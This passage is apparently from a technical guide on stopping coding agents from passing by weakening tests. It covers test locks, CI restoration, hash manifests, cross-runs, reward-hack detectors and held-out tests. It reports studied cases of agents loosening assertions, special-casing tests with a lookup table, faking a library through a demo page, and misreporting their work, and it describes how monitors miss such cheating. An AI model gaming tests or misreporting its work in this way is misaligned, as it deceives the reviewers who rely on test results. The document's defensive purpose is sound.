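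      - run: pytest -c pytest.ini --confcutdir=tests tests
```

For a pull request, GitHub Actions checks out a trial merge of the change into the base branch. `HEAD^1` is the base-branch parent of that merge, so the tests come from the current base branch and the refund code comes from the agent. The `git restore` command also removes files that the pull request added to `tests/`, and `git clean` removes anything that the installation left there. Copying the old files over the new ones would leave these extra files in place, and an added `conftest.py`, for example, could change how the untouched tests behave.

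CI restores the tests after installing the project because installation can run code from the pull request, and that code could rewrite the restored tests. The two options on the last line make pytest use the restored configuration file and ignore any `conftest.py` outside the locked folder.

On GitLab, the job can fetch the target branch, whose name is in the variable `CI_MERGE_REQUEST_TARGET_BRANCH_NAME`, and restore the files from it. The file that defines the job, `.gitlab-ci.yml`, then needs an owner.

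Restoring the original tests before the check stops the agent from passing by editing them, but the agent can still special-case them in its code. That code runs in the same process as pytest, so it could also interfere with pytest directly.

Restoring the original tests in CI also doesn't keep altered tests out of the base branch. Suppose an agent weakens a refund test and its code passes the original version in CI. If nobody has to approve the test edit, it gets merged with the code, and CI restores the weakened version when it checks the next pull request.

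### Cases that ordinary path rules handle badly

Some projects keep tests beside the code, as in `refunds.ts` and `refunds.test.ts`. In `CODEOWNERS`, the pattern `*.test.ts` covers these files wherever they are, and Claude Code's deny rules also match a bare filename pattern at any depth. OpenAI advises against wildcard patterns for read-only access in Codex because they work less reliably on some systems, so each file or folder needs its own entry. New tests would match the pattern too, and a naming convention solves that:

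```
*.test.ts        @shop/refund-owners
*.new.test.ts    @shop/developers
```

Tests inside source files are harder to protect because all of these locks work on whole files. Rust programmers often write unit tests at the bottom of the file they test, and Python allows examples in a function's description that also run as tests. Locking such a file would stop the agent from doing its task, and restoring it in CI would undo the agent's work. The team can move the important tests into separate files, or leave them editable and flag every change to them.

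Overlapping patterns cause failures that are harder to notice. GitHub gives each file only the owners on the last matching line. If someone adds `*.py @shop/python-team` at the end of the refund repository's `CODEOWNERS` file, the Python team becomes the sole owner of the Python refund tests, so the lines for locked files belong at the bottom. If a line lists two teams, one approval from either is enough. A ruleset's "Required reviewers" option can require separate approvals from up to 15 teams. It also accepts patterns starting with `!`, which exempt a path. Those patterns don't work in `CODEOWNERS`, where an exception needs a later line that names another owner or none.

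A path can also end up with no owner. On GitHub, a pattern without an owner lets anyone with write access approve changes. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax, which it highlights when someone views the file. It also assigns no owner if the named person doesn't exist or lacks write access, which might happen when an employee leaves. According to GitLab's *Code Owners syntax and error handling*, GitLab automatically approves entries without a valid owner in merge requests but still applies them on branches that require code-owner approval, which seems to mean that they block the merge there.

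An agent often runs under a developer's own account because the developer's laptop is already logged in to it. If the developer is also the test owner, GitHub treats the agent's pull request as the owner's. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* rules out approving one's own pull request, and a person who assigns an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent can't approve the resulting pull request either. A sole owner therefore has nobody who can approve it, while in a team another owner has to. In the discussion *Allow code owners to review their own PRs*, one user describes avoiding the rule by opening the pull request with one bot account and approving it with another. Automated approval like this would defeat the purpose of a test lock.

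The larger risk is that an agent with the owner's login can do anything the owner can, such as approve a pull request opened by another account or, if the owner is an administrator, merge without any approval. The agent should have its own account with write access, but it shouldn't be an administrator, belong to an owner team, or be on a bypass list. The owner's credentials shouldn't be on the machine where the agent works.

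Codex allows a writable folder for new tests inside a read-only one. GitHub has offered exceptions to path restrictions as a public preview since August 2026, according to its *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026). Claude Code can't reopen a folder inside one that a rule blocks as a whole. The separate `tests_new/` folder avoids the need for an exception in all three tools. A second CI job can run the new tests without counting towards the required check, and the owner can move the good ones into `tests/` later. Adding a test to an existing file still counts as editing that file.

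### A lock that holds without the agent's cooperation

Three measures together keep an agent from benefiting by editing a locked file: code owners must approve changes to it, CI restores the owner's tests before running them, and the agent has a separate account that can't approve changes, bypass protections or edit CI files. Without required approval, altered tests can reach the base branch. Without the restored tests, CI may pass because the tests were edited. An agent using the owner's account can get around both protections.

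The locks on the agent's machine are optional, but they save time because an attempt to edit `tests/` fails immediately instead of after CI has rejected the agent's work. File permissions with the sandbox enabled are probably the best choice for a team that uses one agent product, and a read-only mount suits a team that uses several.

In the shop example, the 3 tests that the new rule makes out of date will fail in the restored run. The owner can update them on a separate branch with the same protections and have the agent's pull request target that branch, so CI restores the updated versions.

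A mistake in any of these files can switch off part of the lock without an error message, so the team should test the lock before relying on it. From the agent's account, someone can open a pull request that changes one assertion in `tests/test_refunds.py` and breaks the refund function so that it passes the changed test. The run with the restored tests should fail, and GitHub should refuse to merge without the refund owners' approval. A second pull request that changes `CODEOWNERS` checks that the ownership file has an owner.

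## Flagging and checking changes to existing tests

Locking works for tests that the agent shouldn't change during a task. It gets in the way when a task, such as renaming a widely used function, requires editing many tests, and it can't cover tests inside source files. In those cases, a team can let the agent edit the tests, then show a reviewer every edit. The agent doesn't have to wait, but the protection depends on the reviewer recognising a weakened test.

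### Why a list of changed files is not enough

The simplest flag lists the test files that a pull request touches:

```bash
git diff --name-only main...refund-approval -- tests
```

This warning appears too often. About half of the agent pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues studied changed tests along with code, and more of them added tests than modified existing ones. A reviewer who sees the same warning on half of pull requests, usually because of a harmless addition, is likely to start ignoring it. The list also leaves out files elsewhere that affect the tests, such as `pytest.ini`.

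Edits within test files also differ in kind, which a list of changed files doesn't show. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) sorted 11,640 test edits that agents made while working on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 74.8% defined or modified a test function, 15.1% changed helpers or fixtures, and 10.1% changed only import lines.

A flag for a changed test should come from the diff, because descriptions of a change can be wrong. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a simulated case at an education company, where a model reports on the tests before 40,000 students get a new exercise. A senior engineer has loosened a check he had no authority to change, so that for the input 900 it accepts 576 or 784 instead of only 576. He described the commit as a cleanup of the worked answers. The model noticed that the check was too loose, but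 it also reported, "Neither the tests nor solution.py were changed." It may have meant that it hadn't changed them itself, but the person deciding on the release would take this to cover the whole branch.

### Sorting test changes by risk

*The Verification Horizon* defines tampering with the test oracle as changing whatever judges correctness, including tests, fixtures, snapshots, stored outputs, assertions, skips and expected values. Most of these edits can also be legitimate, so it helps to sort them by how much checking they could remove.

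| Change | Refund example | Risk | What the reviewer should confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatted | Someone splits a long line in two | Low | The code has the same structure as before |
| Renamed | `test_partial_refund` becomes `test_refund_of_part` | Low | The test tool still finds the test under its new name |
| Added | A new test refunds 501 | Low | The test fails if the new behaviour is missing |
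| Expected value changed | The balance must be 20 instead of 50 | Medium | The requirement calls for the new value |
| Snapshot regenerated | A new stored receipt replaces the old one | Medium | Every changed line has an explanation |
| Assertion loosened | `== 50` becomes `<= 50` | High | The old assertion demanded something the requirement doesn't |
| Skipped | `@pytest.mark.skip` appears above a test | High | There is a reason, and someone will restore the test |
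| Deleted | `test_duplicate_refund_refused` disappears | High | The shop no longer wants the behaviour it checked |

Software can do part of the sorting. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the syntax trees of tests before and after an agent's work. A syntax tree is the structure a parser builds from code, ignoring spacing. The comparison separates tests that are unchanged, only reformatted, edited without weakening, or weakened.

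Even the low-risk changes can cause problems. If a Python file contains two functions with the same name, the later one replaces the earlier one, so an added or renamed test can stop an existing test from running without deleting a line. A new test may also check nothing useful. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes email. The test asserted that the result was 0, that no calls had occurred and that two messages remained, all of which would be true if the function did nothing except return 0. Such a test doesn't weaken the others, but it makes the change look better tested than it is.

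A changed expected value may even be a correction. In one run that Zhong and colleagues counted as cheating, Claude Sonnet 3.7 inverted an assertion that two objects were different, although it had been told not to edit tests. The researchers had deliberately made that assertion wrong, so the agent's version was right. A reviewer has to check the requirement to know that.

Changes to snapshots (stored copies of expected output) are hard to check because regenerating one can change many lines for different reasons. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) describes a harmless case in Catch2, a testing tool for C++. An agent wrote four good tests, which failed before a bug fix and passed after it. The new tests added reports and raised the totals in the tool's printed output, so an existing test that compared the whole output with a snapshot failed. Regenerating the snapshot would be correct there because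 the new tests explain every changed line. If a regenerated snapshot of a receipt showed a different tax amount, that change would need its own explanation.

### Recognising a loosened assertion

Loosened assertions are easy to overlook, since the test keeps its name and still contains a check. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) calls an assertion strong if it checks a specific output, a particular change of state or a nontrivial property. A reviewer can check whether the old assertion was strong by this definition and the new one isn't. Software that sorts assertions this way will leave some for people to read. The study's categories didn't fit 11.58% of the assertions in agents' tests, compared with 1.46% in people's tests, and some of the unrecognised ones called methods that don't exist.

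Agents can also loosen checks on how the code uses other components. Tests often replace an outside service with a mock, a stand-in that records the calls it receives. According to *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), coding agents may relax or drop checks on those calls, such as how many there should be, to get a test to pass. If a refund test requires exactly one call to the payment service and an agent changes that to at least one, the test will no longer catch a refund being paid twice.

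*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) describes a measure called Oracle Strength that could help detect loosened assertions. A tool changes the value that an assertion checks and runs the test to see whether it fails. For example, if the tool changes a balance from 50 to 49, `assert order.balance == 50` fails but `assert order.balance <= 50` still passes. The measure is designed to score finished tests, but a team could apply it before and after an edit, and a drop in the score would show that the edit had loosened the assertion. The score reflects only the wrong values the tool tries, so it could miss some loosened assertions.

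Changes that leave a test with no assertions of its own, the most drastic kind of loosening, are rare. Milanese and colleagues found them in 0.79% of the test methods modified by agent-supported pull requests and 0.49% of those modified by other pull requests. Most of the cases came from a few projects, and some may be refactorings that moved the checks into a helper function, so the figures don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than people do. But they suggest that a warning for every test that loses its last assertion would flag fewer than 1 in 100 modified tests.

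### A manifest of every test

The Python project SCALE-OLM gives reviewers one place to see which tests have changed. According to its *Contributing* guide, the project keeps a test manifest, a text file with one line for each test function. Each line contains the function's name and a short hash of its body, which is a code computed from the body's text that almost certainly changes if the text does.

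An agent that edits a test in OLM goes through these steps:

1. It runs the test suite. One of the tests recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and fails because the manifest is stale.
2. It runs `python scripts/regenerate_manifest.py`, which rewrites the manifest.
3. It submits the new manifest with the pull request. A changed test appears as a changed hash, a new test as an added line, and a deleted test as a removed line.
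4. The project's `CODEOWNERS` file requires an owner to approve any change to the manifest, so the pull request can't merge until the owner has seen the list.

The owners must also approve changes to the check, the regeneration script, the CI workflow that runs the tests, the workflow that merges changes automatically, the coverage policy and `CODEOWNERS` itself. Otherwise an agent could make the check pass regardless of what the manifest contained. Ordinary test files aren't on this list, so an agent can edit them, but any edit will show up in the manifest.

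OLM also rejects pull requests that lower test coverage, the share of the project's code that the tests run. This check catches the deletion of a test that was the only one to run some lines, but it misses a loosened assertion because the test still runs the same lines.

A function like this one could build a manifest for the refund repository:

```python
import ast, hashlib, pathlib

def manifest(root="tests"):
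    lines = []
    for path in sorted(pathlib.Path(root).rglob("test_*.py")):
        for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
            if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef) and node.name.startswith("test"):
                parts = [*node.decorator_list, node.args, *node.body]
                text = "".join(ast.dump(part) for part in parts)
                digest = hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()[:8]
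                lines.append(f"{digest}:{path.as_posix()}::{node.name}")
    return lines
```

The script hashes each test's syntax tree, so reformatting a test doesn't change its hash. It leaves out the function's name, so a renamed test keeps its hash and is easy to recognise. It includes the markers above the function, because a hash of the body alone would miss a skip marker. The text that Python produces for a syntax tree can vary between versions, so everyone should run the script on the Python version that CI uses.

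### What the hashes miss

A test's meaning can change while its code stays the same. Suppose an agent adds a fixture to `conftest.py` that raises the shop's approval limit to 1,000,000 during tests. No refund in the suite then needs approval, so the old tests pass again, and all 40 hashes stay the same. Changes to helper functions, snapshots, data files and constants at the top of a test file can cause the same problem, and the 15.1% of edits to helpers and fixtures in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* suggest that agents commonly touch such code. Adding a hash of each whole file that the tests depend on, including the test-runner configuration, would expose these changes.

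A test listed in a manifest may still not run. For example, a setting in `pytest.ini` can exclude a test without changing its code. CI can compare the manifest with the test tool's report and fail if a listed test didn't run.

A changed hash shows that a test was edited, but not whether the edit was justified. In the refund example, the agent's pull request edits 3 of the 40 tests, so the manifest has 3 new hashes. To see what the edits did, the reviewer can run the old and new tests against the old and new code.

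### Running each version's tests on the other version's code

A cross-run runs the tests from one version of the project on the code from another. Running the base branch's tests on the agent's code, as in the CI job that restores the owner's tests, shows what old behaviour has changed. Running the agent's tests on the old code shows whether they distinguish the two versions.

```bash
base=$(git merge-base main refund-approval)

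# The owner's tests on the agent's code
git worktree add --detach ../new-code refund-approval
git -C ../new-code restore --source="$base" --staged --worktree -- tests pytest.ini

# The agent's tests on the old code
git worktree add --detach ../old-code "$base"
git -C ../old-code restore --source=refund-approval --staged --worktree -- tests

for dir in ../new-code ../old-code; do
  (cd "$dir" && python -m venv .venv &&
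   .venv/bin/pip install -q -e . pytest &&
   .venv/bin/python -m pytest tests)
done
```

The first line finds the commit where the agent's branch split from main, because tests taken from today's main branch could fail due to other people's later changes. Each copy gets its own environment, since otherwise both runs might import the same version of the refund code.

Suppose that the new approval rule accounts for only two of the agent's three test edits. All 40 of the agent's tests pass on its own code. When the owner's 40 tests run on that code, 37 pass and 3 fail:

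- `test_large_refund` refunds 600 and fails because the function now demands a manager's approval.
- `test_full_refund_of_large_order` refunds 900 and fails for the same reason.
- `test_duplicate_refund_refused` sends the same refund twice and fails because the function paid it both times.

The task says nothing about duplicate refunds, so the agent must have broken the refusal while rewriting the function. Its edit to that test hid the mistake:

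```diff
 def test_duplicate_refund_refused():
     order = paid_order(total=80)
     refund(order, amount=30, request_id="r1")
-    with pytest.raises(DuplicateRefund):
-        refund(order, amount=30, request_id="r1")
-    assert order.balance == 50
+    try:
+        refund(order, amount=30, request_id="r1")
+    except DuplicateRefund:
+        pass
+    assert order.balance <= 50
```

The agent's tests then run on the old code, where 38 pass and 2 fail. The duplicate test passes because it accepts either a refusal, which leaves a balance of 50, or a double payment, which leaves 20. The 2 large-refund tests fail because the agent added `approved_by="manager"` to their calls, and the old function has no such parameter.

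This table gives the likely interpretation of each result, assuming that the owner's tests pass on the old code and the agent's tests pass on the new code.

| Test in the pull request | Owner's version on the new code | Agent's version on the old code | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Passes | Passes | The change didn't need this edit. It may be a cleanup or a loosened assertion |
| Edited | Passes | Fails | The old behaviour still holds, and the test now checks something new as well |
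| Edited | Fails | Fails | The behaviour changed. The requirement has to call for it |
| Edited | Fails | Passes | The test now accepts both the old and the new behaviour, so the edit probably loosened it |
| Not edited | Fails | Either | The agent's fixtures, helpers or settings make the test pass |
| Deleted | Passes | No such test | The change didn't need the deletion, so the test can go back |
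| Deleted | Fails | No such test | The deletion hides a change in behaviour. The requirement has to call for it |
| Added | No such test | Fails | The test depends on something new |
| Added | No such test | Passes | The test covers old behaviour or checks too little |

An edit that makes a test accept both versions can be legitimate. If a test relied on the order of a list that was never meant to have a fixed order, sorting the list first improves the test. In the refund example, however, the owner should restore the duplicate test and send the code back.

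If the agent had rewritten that test to expect a second payment, the test would have failed on the old code, just like the two legitimately edited tests. Only the requirement could then distinguish the bad edit from the legitimate ones, so the reviewer has to check every changed behaviour against it.

The reviewer also needs to check why a test failed. The 2 large-refund tests fail on the old code because they use a parameter it doesn't have, so they would fail whatever they asserted. None of the agent's 40 tests requires the function to refuse an unapproved refund, so a function that accepted `approved_by` and ignored it would pass them all. The owner should ask for a test of the refusal. In compiled languages, new tests often won't build against the old code, and the reviewer then learns very little from the run.

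*ADAPT* (2026) automates the comparison for newly written tests. An agent writes tests for a pull request and runs them on the old and new code. If none fails on the old code, the tool reports that the tests are too generic to detect the change. If none passes on the new code, it reports that the assertions are probably wrong or test the wrong behaviour. It also measures how many of the changed lines are run by tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code. When tests fail on the new code, the agent typically rereads that code and adjusts its assertions. That works if the code is correct, but if it contains a bug, the agent may change the test to expect the buggy behaviour.

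Some evidence suggests that running old tests is worthwhile. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gave agents a series of tasks on the same code. Failures in tests from earlier tasks predicted trouble in later tasks, but none of the structural properties it measured did. When the earlier tests passed, the agents' code was as good a starting point as the developers' own.

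The cross-run does not detect a test that passes everywhere but no longer checks the right thing. In an example from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a change altered how a program formats text, but a test of that feature kept passing because it removed the line breaks before comparing. None of the agents updated the test. In the refund repository, the 37 passing tests show that the behaviour they check has not changed, but someone still has to work out which of them the new rule should have changed.

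### How well automatic detectors work

Reviewers can't read every edit closely, so researchers have tested ways to detect cheating automatically. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three methods on 154 difficult contest problems. The researchers checked for edits to the test files, ran test cases the agents hadn't been given, and asked language models to judge the solutions. Each agent received the problem, a file for its solution, a file of test cases and a script that ran them, and it could edit all of these. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. People reviewed the flagged runs. The results below cover Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the last row excludes Gemini.

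| Method | False alarms | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting edits to test files | Every flagged run had a correct solution | All special-casing, since those agents left the test files alone |
| Held-back test cases | 4 of the 14 solutions that passed only the visible cases were honest attempts | 3 solutions that used a rough shortcut and passed everything, and any cheating that also failed the visible cases |
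| GPT-5 as judge | 3 of 296 honest solutions | 2 of 12 cases of cheating |

Gemini was the only agent that touched the test files. In several runs it deleted the test script after all the tests had passed, which Gabor and colleagues attributed to a habit of cleaning up its own files. In one other run it edited the script, but its solution would have passed the original too. Edit detection reliably finds edits, but in this experiment the edits had little to do with wrong solutions.

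The judge did best, but the figures are rough because there were only 12 cases of cheating. The 2 cases it missed both involved a problem with an incorrect test case, which the judge hadn't seen. Gabor and colleagues also expect cheating to be easier to detect in contest problems than in large codebases.

Zhong and colleagues measured that difference with their impossible tasks, where the correct verdict on every pass is known. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to judge the transcripts of passing runs. On the small LiveCodeBench problems, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating. On the multi-file SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

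The monitor missed some cheating because the agent gave a plausible excuse. One task asked for a fix to the Django web framework to stop it relying on outdated names for two database settings. The altered test expected the outdated names to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave them priority and justified this as backward compatibility. Opus 4, acting as the monitor, accepted this because the code supported both the old and new names. A manifest or a cross-run would also have missed the cheating, because the agent hadn't changed a test.

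Editing tests was the Claude agents' main shortcut on the multi-file tasks. Comparing the test files would flag every such edit, including any that a monitor misses. A model's judgement is more useful for detecting what the comparison can't, such as special-casing, and for deciding which flagged edits a person should read first.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) found the same weakness on long tasks. It combined several public collections of transcripts and tested six inexpensive models as detectors. The best reached an AUROC of 0.962, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen cheating run a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. But the four strongest models that covered every collection were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two collections of long runs with tool use. Those collections also differ from the rest in other ways, such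 as the kinds of cheating they contain. False alarm rates ranged from 2.2% of clean runs for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano.

When cheating is rare, most of the pull requests a detector flags can be false alarms, even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 pull requests contain a shortcut, and that a detector catches half of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag about 30 pull requests, about 20 of which contain no shortcut, and miss 10 shortcuts.

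A detector may do better if it can compare runs. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) showed GPT-5.2 either one transcript at a time or several together. Its F1 score was 45% with single transcripts and 63% with several. They call this a detection rate, but F1 also penalises false alarms, so the model didn't necessarily find 63% of the cheating. The transcripts were synthetic, and the models had more trouble with shortcuts they could recognise only by understanding the task.

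Detectors score much higher in narrower settings. Jiang and colleagues reached an average AUC of 0.997 (the same measure as above, calculated within each problem) on contest problems solved by a small model, Qwen3-8B. Their detector combines features of the finished files with the model's internal states, which a team using a commercial agent can't usually read. They also found that detectors trained only on successful cheating were poor at recognising failed attempts. The manifest check and the cross-run should report their results even when the test run fails, because the owner needs to know if an agent weakened one test while still failing another.

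## Writing held-out acceptance tests from the specification

A manifest and a cross-run show what an agent did to the existing tests, but they reveal little about whether new behaviour is right. No existing test covers that behaviour, and a test the agent adds may repeat the agent's misreading of the task. Held-out acceptance tests can cover new behaviour if someone other than the agent writes them from the requirement.

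### Who writes them, when and from what

The best person to write the tests is the one who decided what the change should do, or a colleague who can ask them questions. In the shop, that is one of the refund owners. The test writer works from the task description, the policies it refers to and the behaviour the software is already meant to have, and doesn't look at the agent's code, since a mistake there could carry over into the tests.

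The tests should be ready before the agent starts. Writing them raises questions about the requirement, and at that point the answers can still go into the task description.

*What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) describes an experiment at Factory, a company that sells a coding agent. The agent had to rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. In one setup, a separate model session called the validator wrote a large set of checks before building started, and the builder never saw them. The validator could add checks as it learned more about the original program, but it couldn't weaken one to fit what the builder had produced. On gdal, a tool for processing map data, a single agent reproduced 36% of the behaviour covered by a hidden benchmark suite, while the setup with a validator reproduced 90%.

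The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of writing the checks first. The builder also received findings from the validator over many rounds, and the runs took far longer (96 hours versus 8.5 for one model). Each score comes from a single run, and Factory was testing its own product. The ban on weakening checks is still worth copying, because the temptation to relax a test is strongest after finished code fails it.

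A model can draft the tests if a person checks each one against the specification. It should draft them in a separate session from the one that writes the code. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) uses one model session to turn a specification into tests and another to write instructions for a customer-facing agent that must pass them. The same model can do both jobs, but Rehan warns against using one continuous session for both.

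### A held-out test may demand only what the specification demands

If a held-out test requires more than the specification, an agent can do everything it was asked to do and still fail. Rehan's rule is that a test writer should include a test only if they can cite the clause that requires the expected result.

A vague clause can lead to contradictory tests, even when test writers can cite it. Rehan gives the example of a request for "top customers". One test might expect the agent to ask what "top" means, and another might expect it to answer directly, so no agent could pass both. The remedy is to settle the question with examples in the specification before anyone writes tests.

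An agent that can't see the held-out tests has to guess any names and formats that the task description leaves out. The tests have to call the new code, so the specification should state the function names, parameters and errors they rely on. It should leave open anything the user wouldn't notice, such as how the function stores its data.

Within these limits, the test author can choose the cases. The agent knows the rule but not which amounts, sequences or combinations the tests use. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built or extended other agents from written requirements. For each task, they could try their work on two example cases. Six held-out cases also covered clauses, and interactions between clauses, that were in the requirement but not in the examples. In 11 of the runs that built an agent from scratch, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on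 the example cases, but these 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. A language model did the scoring, so the exact figures are less reliable than test results, but the difference is far too large for that to explain.

Coding benchmarks often break the rule accidentally, so a failed held-out test is a reason to check the test as well as the code.

### SpecBench: separate features against combined ones

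*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a visible suite can miss when the held-out tests follow this rule. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a whole program from a written specification and some starter code. The reference implementations range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. Each passes every test for its task, which shows that a correct program can pass both suites.

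The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features, as a user would. In the database task, for example, the visible tests separately check the commands that join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may use all three in one query. The specification states that the program will receive such combinations, so the held-out tests add no requirements.

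Zhao and colleagues define the held-out gap of a program *c* as

Δ(*c*) = *s*<sub>visible</sub>(*c*) − *s*<sub>held-out</sub>(*c*)

where each *s* is the share of that suite's tests that the program passes. A program that passes every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 percentage points.

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source tool, with several other models. A search program ran each agent repeatedly to improve its earlier code. Nearly every combination of agent and search method came close to passing the whole visible suite, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores under all three search methods. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero, and further rounds of improvement didn't reliably close them.

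The gap grew with the size of the program. The abstract gives the increase as 28 points for every tenfold increase in code. The body of the paper gives 27 and specifies that this is the 90th percentile, the level that nine in ten runs stay below, so the figure describes bad runs rather than typical ones. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. Size is a rough guide, since it explained only about a fifth of the variation and the largest group had only eight tasks.

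Three programs show what can produce a gap.

When agents built a database, they often wrote separate code for each query command. Each piece worked alone, but the pieces had no shared record of which columns belonged to which table. A query that joined employees to departments and then grouped them by a department column failed because the grouping code couldn't find the joined column. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth about 9 percentage points.

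**A lookup table in place of a compiler.** Codex wrote a 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already on the machine, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This new version looked up each program in the table and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search program discarded the genuine compiler because the table had the higher visible score.

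**Claude's C Compiler accepted invalid programs.** The compiler is a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It was developed against an established suite of more than 900 C programs and passes all of them. On SpecBench's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features, but it also compiled invalid programs, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The held-out suite has 61 tests with invalid programs, and the published figures imply that the compiler failed more than 40. The established suite contains only valid programs, so nothing in development had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

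The score of 83.3% is probably generous, because 150 of the 299 tests came from the suite that the compiler already passed. The 61 tests of invalid programs are borderline as held-out tests, but they are fair if the requirement includes rejecting such programs, as Zhao and colleagues argue it does for C. A team whose specification doesn't mention invalid input should add a clause about it before testing for it.

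### Why a gap doesn't prove cheating

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a metric without achieving what it stands for. They reason that a program that meets the specification would pass both suites, so a positive gap shows that the agent gamed the visible tests. The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent that worked honestly would produce the same gap if it got each feature running and then failed at the harder job of combining them.

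When they read the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many more isolated features and missed edge cases. They write that the database agent wasn't deliberately hacking.

Newer models show a similar pattern on a different kind of task. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 long engineering tasks with graded scores instead of pass/fail results. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, the models scored an average of 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases provided. Yet reviewers found attempts to exploit the grading in only 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). On the software tasks, about one in seven attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

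Cole and colleagues list other causes of a gap, including harder hidden cases, deliberate differences between the two sets and random variation. The average gap was 10.6 points where the hidden cases resembled the provided ones and 23.8 where they differed by design. To account for difficulty, the researchers scored the best-known designs on both sets in a task about concrete buildings. The agents' gap was 0.107 larger than that of the best-known designs on a scale from 0 to 1, and about half of this difference was associated with the size of the hidden buildings. A team with an older, trusted version of a program can make the same comparison by running it on both sets of tests. If the trusted version also does worse on the held-out tests, part of the gap comes from the tests.

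A small gap can also mislead. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and some of SpecBench's compiler runs didn't work at all, so it is better to read the held-out pass rate before the gap.

When a held-out test fails, the reviewer should treat the failure as a defect to investigate, not as a judgment of the agent. If the code contains a lookup table or checks for particular test inputs, the agent special-cased the tests, and the rest of its work needs a closer look. Otherwise, the agent probably misunderstood something or ran into a problem it couldn't solve.

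### Showing the agent the tests instead

If tests that combine features find failures that simple ones miss, the team could add them to the visible suite and let the agent fix the failures itself. Zhao and colleagues tried this while keeping the held-out suite the same. The average gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, widened by 25 points in the compiler task, and barely changed in several others.

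They conclude that extra tests help when an agent could do the work but didn't know it was required, and can hurt when the combination itself is hard. The two cases fit this conclusion, although the gap between visible and held-out scores can also narrow because harder visible tests lower the visible score.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of example cases on two tasks, with three runs for each condition. Going from no examples to two raised the average held-out score by 34 points on a translation task and 29 points on a slide-making task. Going from two to four left the translation score almost unchanged and lowered the slide-making score from 33.5 to 15.2. With so few runs, the drop could be chance, but most of the benefit came from the first two examples.

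Extra rounds of feedback from the visible tests can't correct errors those tests don't catch. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible functional and security tests failed the hidden ones. One model's 55 programs all passed the visible tests on the first attempt, so it had nothing to revise, but 5 of them failed the hidden tests. Telling agents to check their work more carefully didn't help either. Cole and colleagues gave finished runs another hour, with or without an instruction to validate every change on the provided cases, and the hidden scores were the same.

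Even complete test coverage can fail if the agent works only towards passing the tests. *Building to the Test* had two agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rebuild a data table from one web framework as a reusable library in another. The 222 tests used to check the results ran against a demo page, because a component library displays nothing until a page uses it. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests while they worked and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Eleven of those runs passed 221 or 222 tests.

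In 7 of those 11 runs, the demo page did some or all of the work the library should have done. The library's versions of those parts were missing, or present but unused. When the researchers disabled the unused parts, the test results didn't change. One agent reported that it had implemented the library, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library in it. The twelfth agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161 of them.

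The tests were correct and hard to memorise, but they checked the demo instead of the library the customer had asked for. A separate page written by the test author would have exposed this. The researchers wrote such pages to score the six runs without access. Held-out tests should use the software as its real users will, without relying on anything the agent supplies for testing.

A team can get most of the benefit of both approaches by showing the agent a few combined cases and holding out different ones. A visible test guides the agent's work, but passing it doesn't show how the program performs on cases the agent hasn't seen.

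### Six tests for the refund rule

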